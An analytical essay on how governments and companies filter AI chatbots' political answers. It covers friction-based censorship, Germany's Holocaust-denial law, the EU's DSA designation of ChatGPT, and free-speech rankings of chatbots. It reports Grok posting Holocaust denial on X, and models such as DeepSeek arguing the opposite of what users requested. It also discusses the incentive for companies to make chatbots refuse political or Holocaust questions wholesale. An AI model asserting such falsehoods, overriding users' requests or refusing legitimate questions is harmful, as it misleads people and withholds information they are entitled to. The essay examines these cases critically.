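A company can't show that users like a filter by pointing out that few of them turn it off. A defender of filtering could reply that the payments created the students' interest in foreign news instead of revealing it, and that most of the encouraged students still didn't renew. Many people do find politics dull, and nobody should make them read about it. But if two months of small payments can change what people want for more than a year, their earlier lack of interest is weak evidence that they had agreed to go without foreign news.

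The participants were mostly students at an elite university, and about a quarter dropped out before the final survey. The experiment also tested websites, and filters may matter more in chatbots. Someone who would never open a foreign newspaper might ask a chatbot why bread is so expensive, and an unfiltered answer could mention the protests. A filter would keep that fact from people who were never going to look for it and who would have no reason to turn the filter off.

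### Small costs and defaults

In her 2017 *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, the political scientist Margaret Roberts describes three ways China controls information. *Fear* is the threat of punishment, which in practice falls mainly on journalists, activists and others with a large audience. *Flooding* buries unwelcome news under distractions. *Friction* leaves information available but makes it take more time or money to reach. Her main example of friction is the Great Firewall, which anyone with a VPN can get past.

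Surveys that Roberts cites found that only 3% to 5% of urban residents used a VPN, and that only half of urban internet users knew the firewall existed. Among people who knew they could get around it but hadn't, most said they had no reason to, didn't know how or found it too much bother, and very few mentioned fear. Frightened people may hide their fear from a survey, but Chen and Yang's records of students' behavior also suggest that fear was rarely the reason.

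Roberts compares friction to a regressive tax because the people who cross the firewall tend to be younger, richer and better educated than those who don't. It also deters fewer people in emergencies. VPN use rose after the deadly chemical explosion in Tianjin in 2015, as it had after the Instagram block.

Bea's menu adds only mild friction, but even that may decide what most people see. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, Johnson and Goldstein (2003) asked Americans whether they would be organ donors. The share who chose or kept donor status was 42% when they had to opt in, 82% when they had to opt out, and 79% when they had to choose without a default.

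The question was hypothetical and had nothing to do with censorship, but the version that made people choose suggests a better design for chatbots. A company could show new users an example of what a filter would remove and ask whether they want it, with neither answer preselected. Their answers would give the company some evidence of what they want. If a government insisted that the filter be on by default, the company could ask why, since people who want it could turn it on themselves.

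### Which countries block foreign assistants?

China keeps foreign assistants out most thoroughly. Its firewall blocks ChatGPT, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services there. A grey market has grown in response. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* describes research by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab on "transfer stations", which resell access to Anthropic's Claude models for as little as a tenth of the official price. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the Ministry of State Security warned developers about such services in June 2026.

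The ministry has an interest in discouraging foreign AI, but its warning has some basis. A reseller who runs a transfer station can store users' questions or secretly substitute a cheaper model. A programmer might accept that risk to get help with code, but someone asking about a banned protest has much more to lose if the reseller keeps records.

Russia has come closer to blocking foreign assistants but has not done so. A draft law of March 2026 would have allowed the state to ban them. The government dropped that power in June, partly because many Russian online services run on foreign models with downloadable weights, according to *Российские власти передумали запрещать иностранные нейросети* (2026), from the Russian technology site CNews. Kuteynikov and Popovets (2026) point out in *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* that the law that took effect on 1 September covers large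 models available to users in Russia, so it may still apply to foreign developers.

Russians still can't open ChatGPT directly, because OpenAI refuses connections from Russian addresses. Gazeta.Ru's *Заблокируют ли зарубежные нейросети в России?* (2026) quotes a consultant who said in March that the companies, not Russia, had imposed the restrictions. People get round them with VPNs or through Telegram bots whose owners are usually unknown. The Russian government isn't to blame for OpenAI's decision, but it can't cite ChatGPT as an alternative that makes filtering at home harmless.

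An alternative run from abroad can also suddenly become unavailable. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended its two newest models for everyone after the US government ordered it to cut off foreign nationals, according to TechnoMag's *US Government Orders Anthropic to Cut Off Top AI Models*.

Some blocks leave people plenty of choice. Cybernews' *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude, citing security risks* reports that in October 2026 Sweden's government stopped its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude at work, citing the security of official information, and told them to use approved tools such as Microsoft Copilot. Staff can still use ChatGPT at home, including to ask about their own ministers.

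### A global version beside a national one

If a government's chatbot follows an official line, the company that built it may point out that the global version is still available. In the UAE, however, the global ChatGPT will also follow Emirati law, though with notices. Using it therefore avoids only the restrictions specific to the reported government version, since those imposed by law apply to both.

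An auditor can find out how much of an alternative the global version is by asking it, from inside the country, the questions that the national version won't answer. Users who switch gain a lot if it answers nearly all of them, but little except the notices if it withholds the same facts.

The auditor should also check for obstacles to using the global version. The national version might come free with every phone contract and be the only one that can renew a driving licence, while the global version costs $20 a month and understands the local dialect poorly. Most people would then use the national version for nearly everything, including questions about politics. Some of these differences are legitimate, since a government has good reasons to connect its own chatbot to its own services. It could still reduce the harm by limiting the chatbot to those services. A chatbot that only renews licences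 does not need a political line, and it can tell users who ask about the president to look elsewhere.

### Running a model at home

Downloadable, or open-weight, models are harder for a government to block because they can run on the user's own computer. Albergotti suggests that people in strictly censored countries may turn to them, especially now that some are small enough to run on a phone. A downloaded model keeps working if a foreign company withdraws its service, and users don't have to share their questions with any company.

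This is still hard for someone without technical skill. She has to learn that such models exist, choose one that fits her phone's memory and find a download site that her government hasn't blocked. The small model will contain less information than the one behind a commercial chatbot. It may have no record of who approved the shooting in Ostrania, and could produce a made-up name. Without an internet connection, it also can't provide last week's news, which may be what she needs most.

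Most people therefore benefit mainly when someone with the skills puts a model into a simple app for them. Albergotti suggests that opposition parties and dissidents could distribute versions tuned to question their rulers, although those would have their own slant. Governments can also pressure whoever distributes the apps. In 2017, for example, Apple removed many VPN apps from its Chinese app store to comply with local rules.

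Freely available weights can also carry restrictions from training, so assistants built on the same model may offer less choice than they seem to. In Russia, according to Kuteynikov and Popovets, Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro using the weights of Qwen, a Chinese model from Alibaba, and T-Bank and the telecoms company MTS also built their assistants on Qwen. If Qwen's developers had trained it to avoid a subject, a Russian who switched between these assistants might get the same refusal from each, unless further tuning had removed it. An auditor assessing the alternatives in a country should therefore count the underlying models rather than the brands.

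### When a switch is illegal or dangerous

A company can't lawfully let users switch off a restriction that the law requires. It can still let them switch off the restrictions it adopted by choice, and tell them which parts of the filter are fixed.

Governments may make even that difficult. Russia's new law offers state support to developers whose models gain "sovereign" or "national" status, and one condition is an assessment against "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The assessment procedure was still a proposal in early October 2026. Kuteynikov and Popovets write that accredited laboratories would test a model's answers and try to get past its safeguards. A model that let users turn off the values filter would presumably fail, so a developer that wanted the support would have a strong reason not to offer that option.

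Turning off a political filter may be risky even where it is legal. Stanford APARC's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts* explains that friction helps China's government identify people it might want to watch, because those who take the trouble to cross the firewall are unusually interested in politics. A company that recorded who had turned off a political filter would have a more precise list, and a court could order it to hand the list over.

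The company can avoid creating a list of people who turned the filter off by leaving it off by default. Only people who wanted less politics would then have changed the setting, and few governments would bother to pursue them. If the law requires the filter to start switched on, the company can store each user's choice on their phone instead of in an account. Users' questions could still expose them, so this helps only if the company also keeps few records of conversations.

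Another way to protect users is to have one switch control several kinds of content. In Chen and Yang's experiment, 77% of the men and 62% of the women who used the tool visited pornographic sites with it at least once, so it is hard to infer a student's politics from owning a VPN. A single chatbot switch for all adult material, including politics, would similarly hide a user's reason for turning it on, but someone who wanted to avoid only sexual content would lose political information too. Separate switches would give users more control but reveal more about them. In a country that jails critics, hiding users' interests is probably more important than giving them that extra control.

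### Children and schools

Consent can't justify a filter for a young child, because she can't yet judge what it removes, and her parents usually decide for her. Kukathas admitted that his theory leaves children at the mercy of their groups, a result that Baccarini and Perhat consider a serious fault. They argue that children need an education that lets them make a different choice later.

Only a child's own interests can justify filtering what she sees, and they support some restrictions much better than others. A nine-year-old benefits from a chatbot that won't describe torture in detail, but it is hard to see how she benefits from one that says the police never shot anyone. Even the reasons for filtering violence weaken as she grows up, so the filter should loosen. The UN's *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989), which nearly every country has joined, gives children their own right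 to seek and receive information.

Schools complicate this because they have to select what they teach, and pupils can't leave to use another chatbot. The US Supreme Court considered a New York school board's removal of library books in *Board of Education v. Pico* (1982). Under the main opinion, schools had wide control over the curriculum but could not remove library books simply because officials disliked the ideas in them. Only a minority of the justices fully endorsed that reasoning, but the distinction is useful for chatbots. A school's chatbot is part of the curriculum when it sets a history exercise, but more like the library when a pupil asks it something out of curiosity.

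A pupil with a phone and an internet connection can check the school's answer at home. If a pupil's only computer is the school's tablet, its filter may cover everything she can consult, which puts her in much the same position as Dina. A ministry that buys one chatbot for every school therefore can't justify filtering by pointing to the alternatives that better-off families have. It can fit the chatbot to pupils' ages and the national curriculum, but answers about the government have to pass the fact test.

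## How should the speech laws of democracies be judged?

Most of the governments that have failed these tests so far have few defenders in the West. But democracies restrict political speech too, and a company that accepts their laws without applying the same tests is only favoring governments it likes. Germany is the hardest case because many people who oppose censorship elsewhere support its ban on approving of or denying Nazi crimes, which can carry a prison sentence.

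### Germany's exception

Section 130 of Germany's Criminal Code sets a maximum of five years in prison for publicly denying, approving of or playing down the Nazi genocide in a way that could disturb the public peace. A separate clause, added in 2005, sets a maximum of three years for "approving, glorifying or justifying" Nazi rule in a way that disturbs the public peace and violates the victims' dignity. Both clauses restrict a viewpoint, since Germans may say that Nazi rule was evil but not that its violence was right. The 2005 clause does not apply to people who praise Stalin's violence.

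The 2005 clause reached Germany's highest court after the authorities banned that year's event in memory of Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy, which a man wanted to hold annually in the Bavarian town of Wunsiedel. Under the German constitution, a law that limits opinions normally has to be "general", meaning it does not single out particular beliefs. The Federal Constitutional Court admitted in its summary of the case, *§ 130.4 of the Criminal Code is compatible with Article 5.1* (2009), that the clause is not general, because it covers only praise of National Socialism. The Court upheld the clause anyway, as an exception, reasoning that the post-war constitution was largely a response to Nazi rule and so leaves room for limits on propaganda approving of that rule.

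The exception is narrow. The Court held that the state may not ban Nazi ideas merely because of their intellectual effect, and that keeping the public peace does not include preventing a "poisoning of the intellectual climate". It is a crime to express approval of the Nazi regime's violence and arbitrary rule, but a German may still praise particular measures of the Nazi government.

The ruling is weakest on harm. The Court accepted the legislature's view that people today will generally see such approval as an attack on those whose worth and rights it again calls into question. This assumption about a whole class of speech is plausible, but it does not establish the direct link to a threat that the UN Human Rights Committee requires.

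The Wunsiedel ruling did not cover Holocaust denial. In 1994 the same court held that freedom of opinion does not protect denial, because it is a factual claim that the evidence has proved false. The fact test supports this reasoning, since a reader who never sees the false claim that nobody was gassed at Auschwitz loses no true information.

A denial ban could still apply to honest corrections. For decades the memorial at Auschwitz gave the death toll as four million, until its historian Franciszek Piper showed that about 1.1 million was more accurate. A law against lowering the official number would have prohibited that correction. Germany exempts research and teaching from its ban, and its courts review convictions. In 2018 the Constitutional Court overturned a man's conviction for playing down Nazi crimes because the lower courts had not shown that his statements threatened the public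 peace.

### Two denials before the European Court

In January 2010 Udo Pastörs, a leader of the far-right NPD, spoke in a German state parliament the day after it held a Holocaust memorial event. He referred to "the so-called Holocaust" and accused the other parties of imposing their "Auschwitz projections" on the German people. The courts convicted him of defamation and of violating the memory of the dead, and gave him a suspended sentence of eight months. They did not use section 130, but they convicted him because they understood the speech as Holocaust denial.

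Speech in parliament normally gets very strong protection. But in *Pastörs v. Germany* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights rejected a free speech complaint from Udo Pastörs, who had been convicted over a speech in a German state parliament, as manifestly ill-founded. The court held that he had deliberately stated untruths to defame Jews, and that states that experienced the Nazi horrors may have a special moral responsibility to distance themselves from those horrors.

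The German judges punished Pastörs for only some of his remarks. They held that he was free to call the memorial event a "theatrical display of concern" and to complain of a "guilt cult". A chatbot can make the same distinction by helping a user argue that Germany commemorates the Holocaust too much, without claiming that the Holocaust never happened.

Doğu Perinçek, a Turkish politician, had more success at the European Court of Human Rights. At events in Switzerland in 2005, he acknowledged massacres between Armenians and Muslims in the Ottoman Empire but called the Armenian genocide "an international lie". A Swiss court fined him. The European Court's Grand Chamber found that the fine violated his freedom of expression, by ten votes to seven according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

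The European Court of Human Rights' press release *Grand Chamber judgment in the case of Perinçek v. Switzerland* (2015) gives the Court's reasons. Perinçek was speaking on a matter of public interest and had not expressed hatred of Armenians. Switzerland had no direct link to the events of 1915, and there was no sign of tension there between Turks and Armenians. A criminal conviction was a severe response. In Holocaust cases the Court had always presumed that denial could be incitement to racial hatred, but it would not presume this about Perinçek.

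The cases differ because Pastörs denied the killing while Perinçek disputed what to call it. But the Court relied more on hatred and history than on this difference, so it gives Armenians less protection than Jews. The dissenting judges' joint opinion called the Armenian genocide a clearly established historical fact. The emphasis on local history is also awkward because a country where many victims' descendants now live may have less power to punish denial than the country whose government did the killing. A company, at least, can easily apply the Court's reasoning. If German history justifies the German rule, a chatbot should follow that rule in Germany but not in Brazil.

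The UN Human Rights Committee has been less consistent. In *Faurisson v. France* (1996), it accepted France's conviction of an academic who denied that the Nazis had used gas chambers to kill people, reasoning that his statements could encourage antisemitism. Its *General comment No. 34* (2011) calls laws that penalize opinions about historical facts incompatible with the Covenant. Germany's ban is doubtful under that wording unless denial counts as incitement or as something other than an opinion.

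### Grok's post about Auschwitz

In November 2025, Grok wrote in a public French-language post on X that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau were designed for "disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus" and not for mass executions. The post had a million views within about two days, according to *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'*. Grok later posted that the reply was wrong and pointed to the evidence of mass murder. When the Associated Press tested Grok that Friday, its answers about Auschwitz appeared accurate.

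Contesting Nazi crimes against humanity is a crime in France. Several ministers reported the post, two rights groups filed a complaint, and Paris prosecutors added it to their investigation of X, opened in January 2025 over its algorithms. Reuters' *Why French prosecutors are investigating Elon Musk's X* (2026) lists seven suspected offences, including fraudulent data extraction and complicity in possessing child abuse images. Musk did not appear for questioning in April 2026. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that investigating judges took charge of the case in May. The case still included denial of crimes against humanity, according to NDTV's *French Prosecutors Seek Charges Against Elon Musk's X Over Child Abuse Content*.

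Musk called the original investigation politically motivated. That is hard to test because the file contains so many different accusations, but France had already used the denial charge against one of its own politicians. In 2016 a Paris court fined Jean-Marie Le Pen, the founder of the National Front, €30,000 for calling the gas chambers a "detail" of history.

The case shows why a duty not to assert a falsehood is different from a ban on discussing a subject.

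| Request | Under a duty not to assert the falsehood | Under a ban on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Did the Nazis use the gas chambers at Auschwitz to kill people? | Answers yes and gives the evidence | Refuses |
| What do Holocaust deniers claim, and why are they wrong? | Explains the claims and rebuts them | Refuses |
| Write a post saying the gas chambers were for disinfection | Refuses | Refuses |

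The duty improves the answers to the first two requests, while the ban would keep people from learning about the Holocaust. When xAI corrects Grok's own false answer, it silences nobody, because no person was trying to express that opinion through Grok. But applying the duty to the request for a post limits what a user can say. A novelist might need such a speech for a character, and a chatbot could reasonably write it. German law targets public statements, so a private draft is much less of a problem than Grok's post on X.

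The penalty affects which rule a company follows. If one false sentence could lead to a conviction, a company's safest course would be to make its chatbot refuse every question about Auschwitz. A court can weaken that incentive by asking what the company knew and how quickly it fixed the fault, instead of treating each error as a crime. xAI's record matters because earlier that year it had taken down posts that appeared to praise Hitler.

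A general duty to tell the truth would be far more dangerous, since governments often call accusations against them false. Holocaust denial is unusual because the evidence against it is overwhelming and public, independent courts and historians have examined that evidence for decades, and the officials enforcing the ban are not the people accused. In Ostrania, a law against "falsely" linking the interior minister to the shooting would have none of these safeguards.

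### Is the ban wrong everywhere, or does history justify it?

Some opponents reject denial bans in every country. They argue that a government allowed to outlaw one false account of history will outlaw others, and that a trial gives deniers publicity and lets them pose as martyrs. As an alternative to bans, they can point to the libel case that the British writer David Irving brought against the historian Deborah Lipstadt, who had called him a Holocaust denier. He lost in 2000 after her side showed in detail how he had distorted the evidence. When Austria imprisoned Irving for denial in 2006, Lipstadt opposed the sentence. Critics also note that German courts convicted Nazi propagandists such as Julius Streicher in the 1920s without stopping the party's rise.

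These examples are good evidence that a country can fight denial without a ban, but weaker evidence that Germany would lose nothing by repealing its own. Britain, unlike Germany, never had a Nazi government, and the failed prosecutions of the 1920s don't show what would have happened without them. The objection is strongest as a warning to other countries about copying Germany's ban.

Russia shows the danger of treating a painful history as enough to justify a speech law. In 2014 it made "rehabilitation of Nazism" a crime, in language that sounds much like Germany's, but the law also covers false statements about the Soviet Union's conduct in the Second World War. In 2016 a court in Perm fined Vladimir Luzgin 200,000 roubles for sharing an article which correctly said that the Soviet Union and Germany had both invaded Poland in 1939. Russia suffered terribly under the Nazi invasion, so its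 law would pass a test based on painful history alone.

A country's history can explain why it fears a particular kind of speech, but it doesn't show that the law is a suitable response to that fear. Germany's ban protects facts about crimes an earlier German government committed, while Russia's protects the reputation of a state whose successor is still in power. A court used the Russian law to punish someone for repeating a fact.

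### Do courts and elections make the difference?

A more promising defence is that Germany has independent courts, free elections and a free press, so the public can correct a bad speech law. If these safeguards were enough, laws against insulting a king or a state should do little harm in democracies. The evidence from Spain, South Korea and Thailand is mixed.

Spain punishes serious insults to the king with up to two years in prison, while insulting an ordinary person usually brings no more than a fine. Democratic institutions did not prevent bad convictions. Spanish courts convicted two Catalans for burning a photograph of the royal couple in 2007, and Spain's Constitutional Court upheld the verdict. The European Court of Human Rights later found a violation in *Stern Taulats and Roura Capellera v. Spain* (2018). A Spanish court also sentenced the rapper Valtònyc to three and a half years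 for lyrics that it said insulted the Crown, glorified terrorism and made threats. He fled to Belgium, where judges considering his extradition questioned Belgium's own 1847 law against insulting the king. Belgium's Constitutional Court struck down that law in 2021.

South Korea's military-backed government made it a crime in 1975 for Koreans to defame the state to foreigners. Parliament repealed the law in 1988, soon after the country became a democracy, and in 2015 the Constitutional Court ruled that it had been unconstitutional. The reform was incomplete, because damaging the national flag to insult the country can still bring up to five years in prison, and true statements can be prosecuted as criminal defamation.

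Thailand also holds elections. In 2023 the Move Forward party won the most seats after campaigning to soften section 112, the lèse-majesté law. The Constitutional Court ruled that this campaign was an attempt to overthrow the constitutional monarchy, and in August 2024 it dissolved the party and banned its leaders from politics for ten years. The court thus punished the party for trying to change the law through an election.

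The argument from institutions works only in a narrower form. Whether people can use a country's institutions to challenge a speech law matters more than whether the country is generally democratic. Germans may lawfully campaign to repeal section 130, and some do. Thais who proposed only to amend section 112 had their party dissolved. Spaniards can campaign against their law on insulting the king and appeal to judges abroad, which makes a mistake easier to correct, but the law still gives him protection that other people lack.

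Not all of Germany's speech laws meet this standard. In 2021 Germany extended section 188 of its Criminal Code, which gives politicians extra protection, to cover insults. An insult that could seriously hamper a politician's public work can be punished with up to three years in prison, compared with two for a public insult to anyone else. In November 2024 police searched a Bavarian man's home over an image that called the economy minister a *Schwachkopf*, roughly "moron". A chatbot company should be much more suspicious of section 188 than of the ban on denial, because section 188 protects people who hold power now.

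### Three measures on AI's political answers

Democracies have also begun to deal with political answers from AI directly. The measures differ in how much force they use.

| Measure | Whom it binds | What it asks | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU designation of ChatGPT | OpenAI | Assess and reduce risks, undergo audits, give researchers data | Compels a process |
| Dutch findings on voting advice | Nobody | Voters should not rely on the advice, and developers should prevent it | Advises |
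| US order on "woke AI" | Federal agencies and, through contracts, their suppliers | Buy models that meet two principles | Sets terms for buying |

On 31 August 2026 the EU designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under its Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to start assessing and reducing risks, including risks to elections, public security and fundamental rights. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that an outside auditor will check OpenAI's compliance each year and that the company can be fined up to 6% of its global revenue for a breach.

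ChatGPT's designation as a very large online search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use its search function each month. It is less clear how the law applies when ChatGPT answers without searching. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and says it can examine the functions behind it. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that the chat function could count as a "related system", which OpenAI would also have to assess.

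None of this requires or forbids a particular political answer. But the duty to reduce harm to elections is vague, and a cautious company could meet it by making ChatGPT refuse more political questions. The Act also treats harm to free expression and media pluralism as a risk, so an assessment that ignored needless refusals would be incomplete. The Act defines illegal content to include anything illegal under a member state's law, if that law is compatible with EU law. This could cover speech banned by Spain's insult law as well as by Germany's denial ban. Vetted researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI, which could help them find political restrictions that they now have to infer from matched prompts.

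Before the October 2025 election, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) compared four chatbots with two established online voting guides. Its *AP warns* (2025) reported that either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA came first in over 56% of cases, and in over 80% for one chatbot. Some parties, such as the centre-right CDA, hardly ever appeared, even when a user's views matched theirs exactly. The authority did not think anyone had biased the chatbots on purpose, according to TRT World's *AI chatbots ‘unreliable and biased’ in election guidance, says Dutch watchdog*.

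The Dutch data protection authority (AP) tested five chatbots before the local elections of March 2026. The chatbots declined to give advice in only 7% of requests. ANP's *Chatbots die stemadvies geven, negeren lokale partijen, klaagt AP* reports that when they named a first choice, it was a local party in 1% of cases, although such parties had won 36% of the vote at the previous elections. The test users' views may not have matched the electorate's, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

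The Dutch data protection authority (AP) wants developers to stop chatbots from giving voting advice. This restriction would apply equally to every party, and users would still have other voting guides. They could also still get information from chatbots, which the authority says can be useful for summarising party programmes, according to Security.NL's *AP adviseert opnieuw om AI-chatbots niet te gebruiken voor stemadvies*.

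The American measure, President Trump's July 2025 order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", directs federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. A model should be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and it should be politically neutral, avoiding "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into contracts. Its guidance relies heavily on disclosure, with agencies asking suppliers for documents such as usage policies and summaries of how a model works, and for a way to report answers that break the principles.

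The order does not bar companies from selling a "woke" chatbot to the public, which makes it much milder than India's 2024 advisory. But it calls for neutrality while naming only one side's ideas as dogma. Imagining the opposite order is a useful check. If another president told agencies to avoid "dogmas such as nationalism", many supporters of the current order would probably see a political demand. The order could also affect ordinary users if a company changed its model for everyone to win federal contracts. The US Supreme Court limited this kind of pressure in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), which held that the government may not use funding conditions to control what recipients say outside the programme it is paying for.

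### A ranking of laws and chatbots

The Future of Free Speech tried to compare countries and chatbots on a single scale. Its *AI Laws and Chatbots Face a Global Free Speech Test* (2025) summarises a study of AI rules in the United States, the EU, Brazil, South Korea, India and China. The study ranked the United States first and Brazil near the top. It warned that the EU's rules could encourage self-censorship, that South Korea's defamation law and pre-election ban on campaign deepfakes were too strict, and that India's rules left officials too much discretion. It concluded that China builds censorship into AI itself.

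To assess the chatbots, the researchers read companies' policies and ran more than 500 prompts, many of which asked for arguments or social media posts from a particular viewpoint. Grok 4 ranked as the most open, followed by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 and Mistral Medium 3.1. Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 were the most restrictive.

The full report, by Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025), includes a separate experiment by Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University. They took 50 headlines from news sites popular in the United States, had AI models turn them into 264 questions, and asked GPT-4o, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 to argue both sides of each. No model refused, but when asked for a social media post arguing "no", GPT-4o and DeepSeek argued "yes" 22% of the time. When asked for a post saying that China was destabilising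 the Middle East by supplying Iran with missile fuel materials, DeepSeek wrote that China strictly follows international law.

An AI judge classified the posts and agreed with human coders 89% of the time, so some of the reversals may be classification errors. But the same judge found that Gemini took the requested side in 97% or 98% of its posts, which suggests that most of the reversals were real. Some did not look political, as when models would not argue that event organisers should care less about safety, or that bisexual people should feel ashamed.

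A critic could object that the study's yardstick favours the American approach. Countries score higher for restricting little speech, and chatbots score higher for engaging with "lawful but controversial" requests. American law restricts less political speech than almost any other, so the United States starts with a large advantage. What counts as lawful also varies by country. A request for a Holocaust denial post is lawful in Texas, but in Berlin it is a request for criminal material if the user plans to publish the post. Greene and Shapiro's questions came mostly from American political news, so their results may not apply to disputes in Brazil or India.

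The objection affects some conclusions more than others. Someone who thinks Germany's ban on Holocaust denial is justified can reasonably dismiss a low score for it, but would still have to explain China's rules or a chatbot that argues the opposite of what a user asked for. The ranking also measures openness rather than accuracy. Grok led it in October 2025 and posted its falsehood about Auschwitz the following month.

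### Friends and rivals

Governments notice when others apply a standard selectively. When Turkey tightened its control of social media in 2020, supporters of the change in parliament cited Germany's law requiring platforms to remove illegal posts quickly. If Western companies obey Germany's speech laws without question but denounce Turkey's, Turkish officials can fairly ask what the difference is.

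One way to check for favouritism is to have a reviewer at the company judge each law without knowing which country it comes from. The reviewer would receive a description of what the law forbids, whom it protects, the penalty, who decides, and what has happened to people who campaigned against it. Spain's law on insulting the king and Thailand's would look similar in purpose and very different in severity. The reviewer should conclude that the Thai law is more dangerous, but that neither law justifies refusing to write a limerick about a monarch's spending. A reviewer who knew the countries might have excused Spain's law.

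The company's response should then depend on each country's institutions. In Spain it can write the limerick and fight any order in court. If it loses in the Spanish courts, it has a good chance of winning at the European Court of Human Rights. In Thailand a lawsuit is less likely to succeed, and treating the country like Spain would ignore the danger to users, who face years in prison. The company may therefore have to warn them, limit the restriction to Thailand and label it.

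The same standard can also favour a rival. If the United States may set political conditions for the chatbots its civil servants use, so may the UAE. A company that accepts the American contract then has no principled reason to reject an Emirati one merely because it contains such conditions. It would need to object to the conditions themselves, for instance by refusing to make either government's chatbot state something false or to let either contract change what the public reads.

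Germany's ban on Holocaust denial remains an uncomfortable case because it restricts a viewpoint and may not be necessary. But it protects the victims of a fallen regime and hides no facts. A company can follow it in Germany without taking part in political censorship, as long as its chatbot still answers questions about the Holocaust, explains what deniers claim, and helps German users write to parliament to ask for the ban's repeal.
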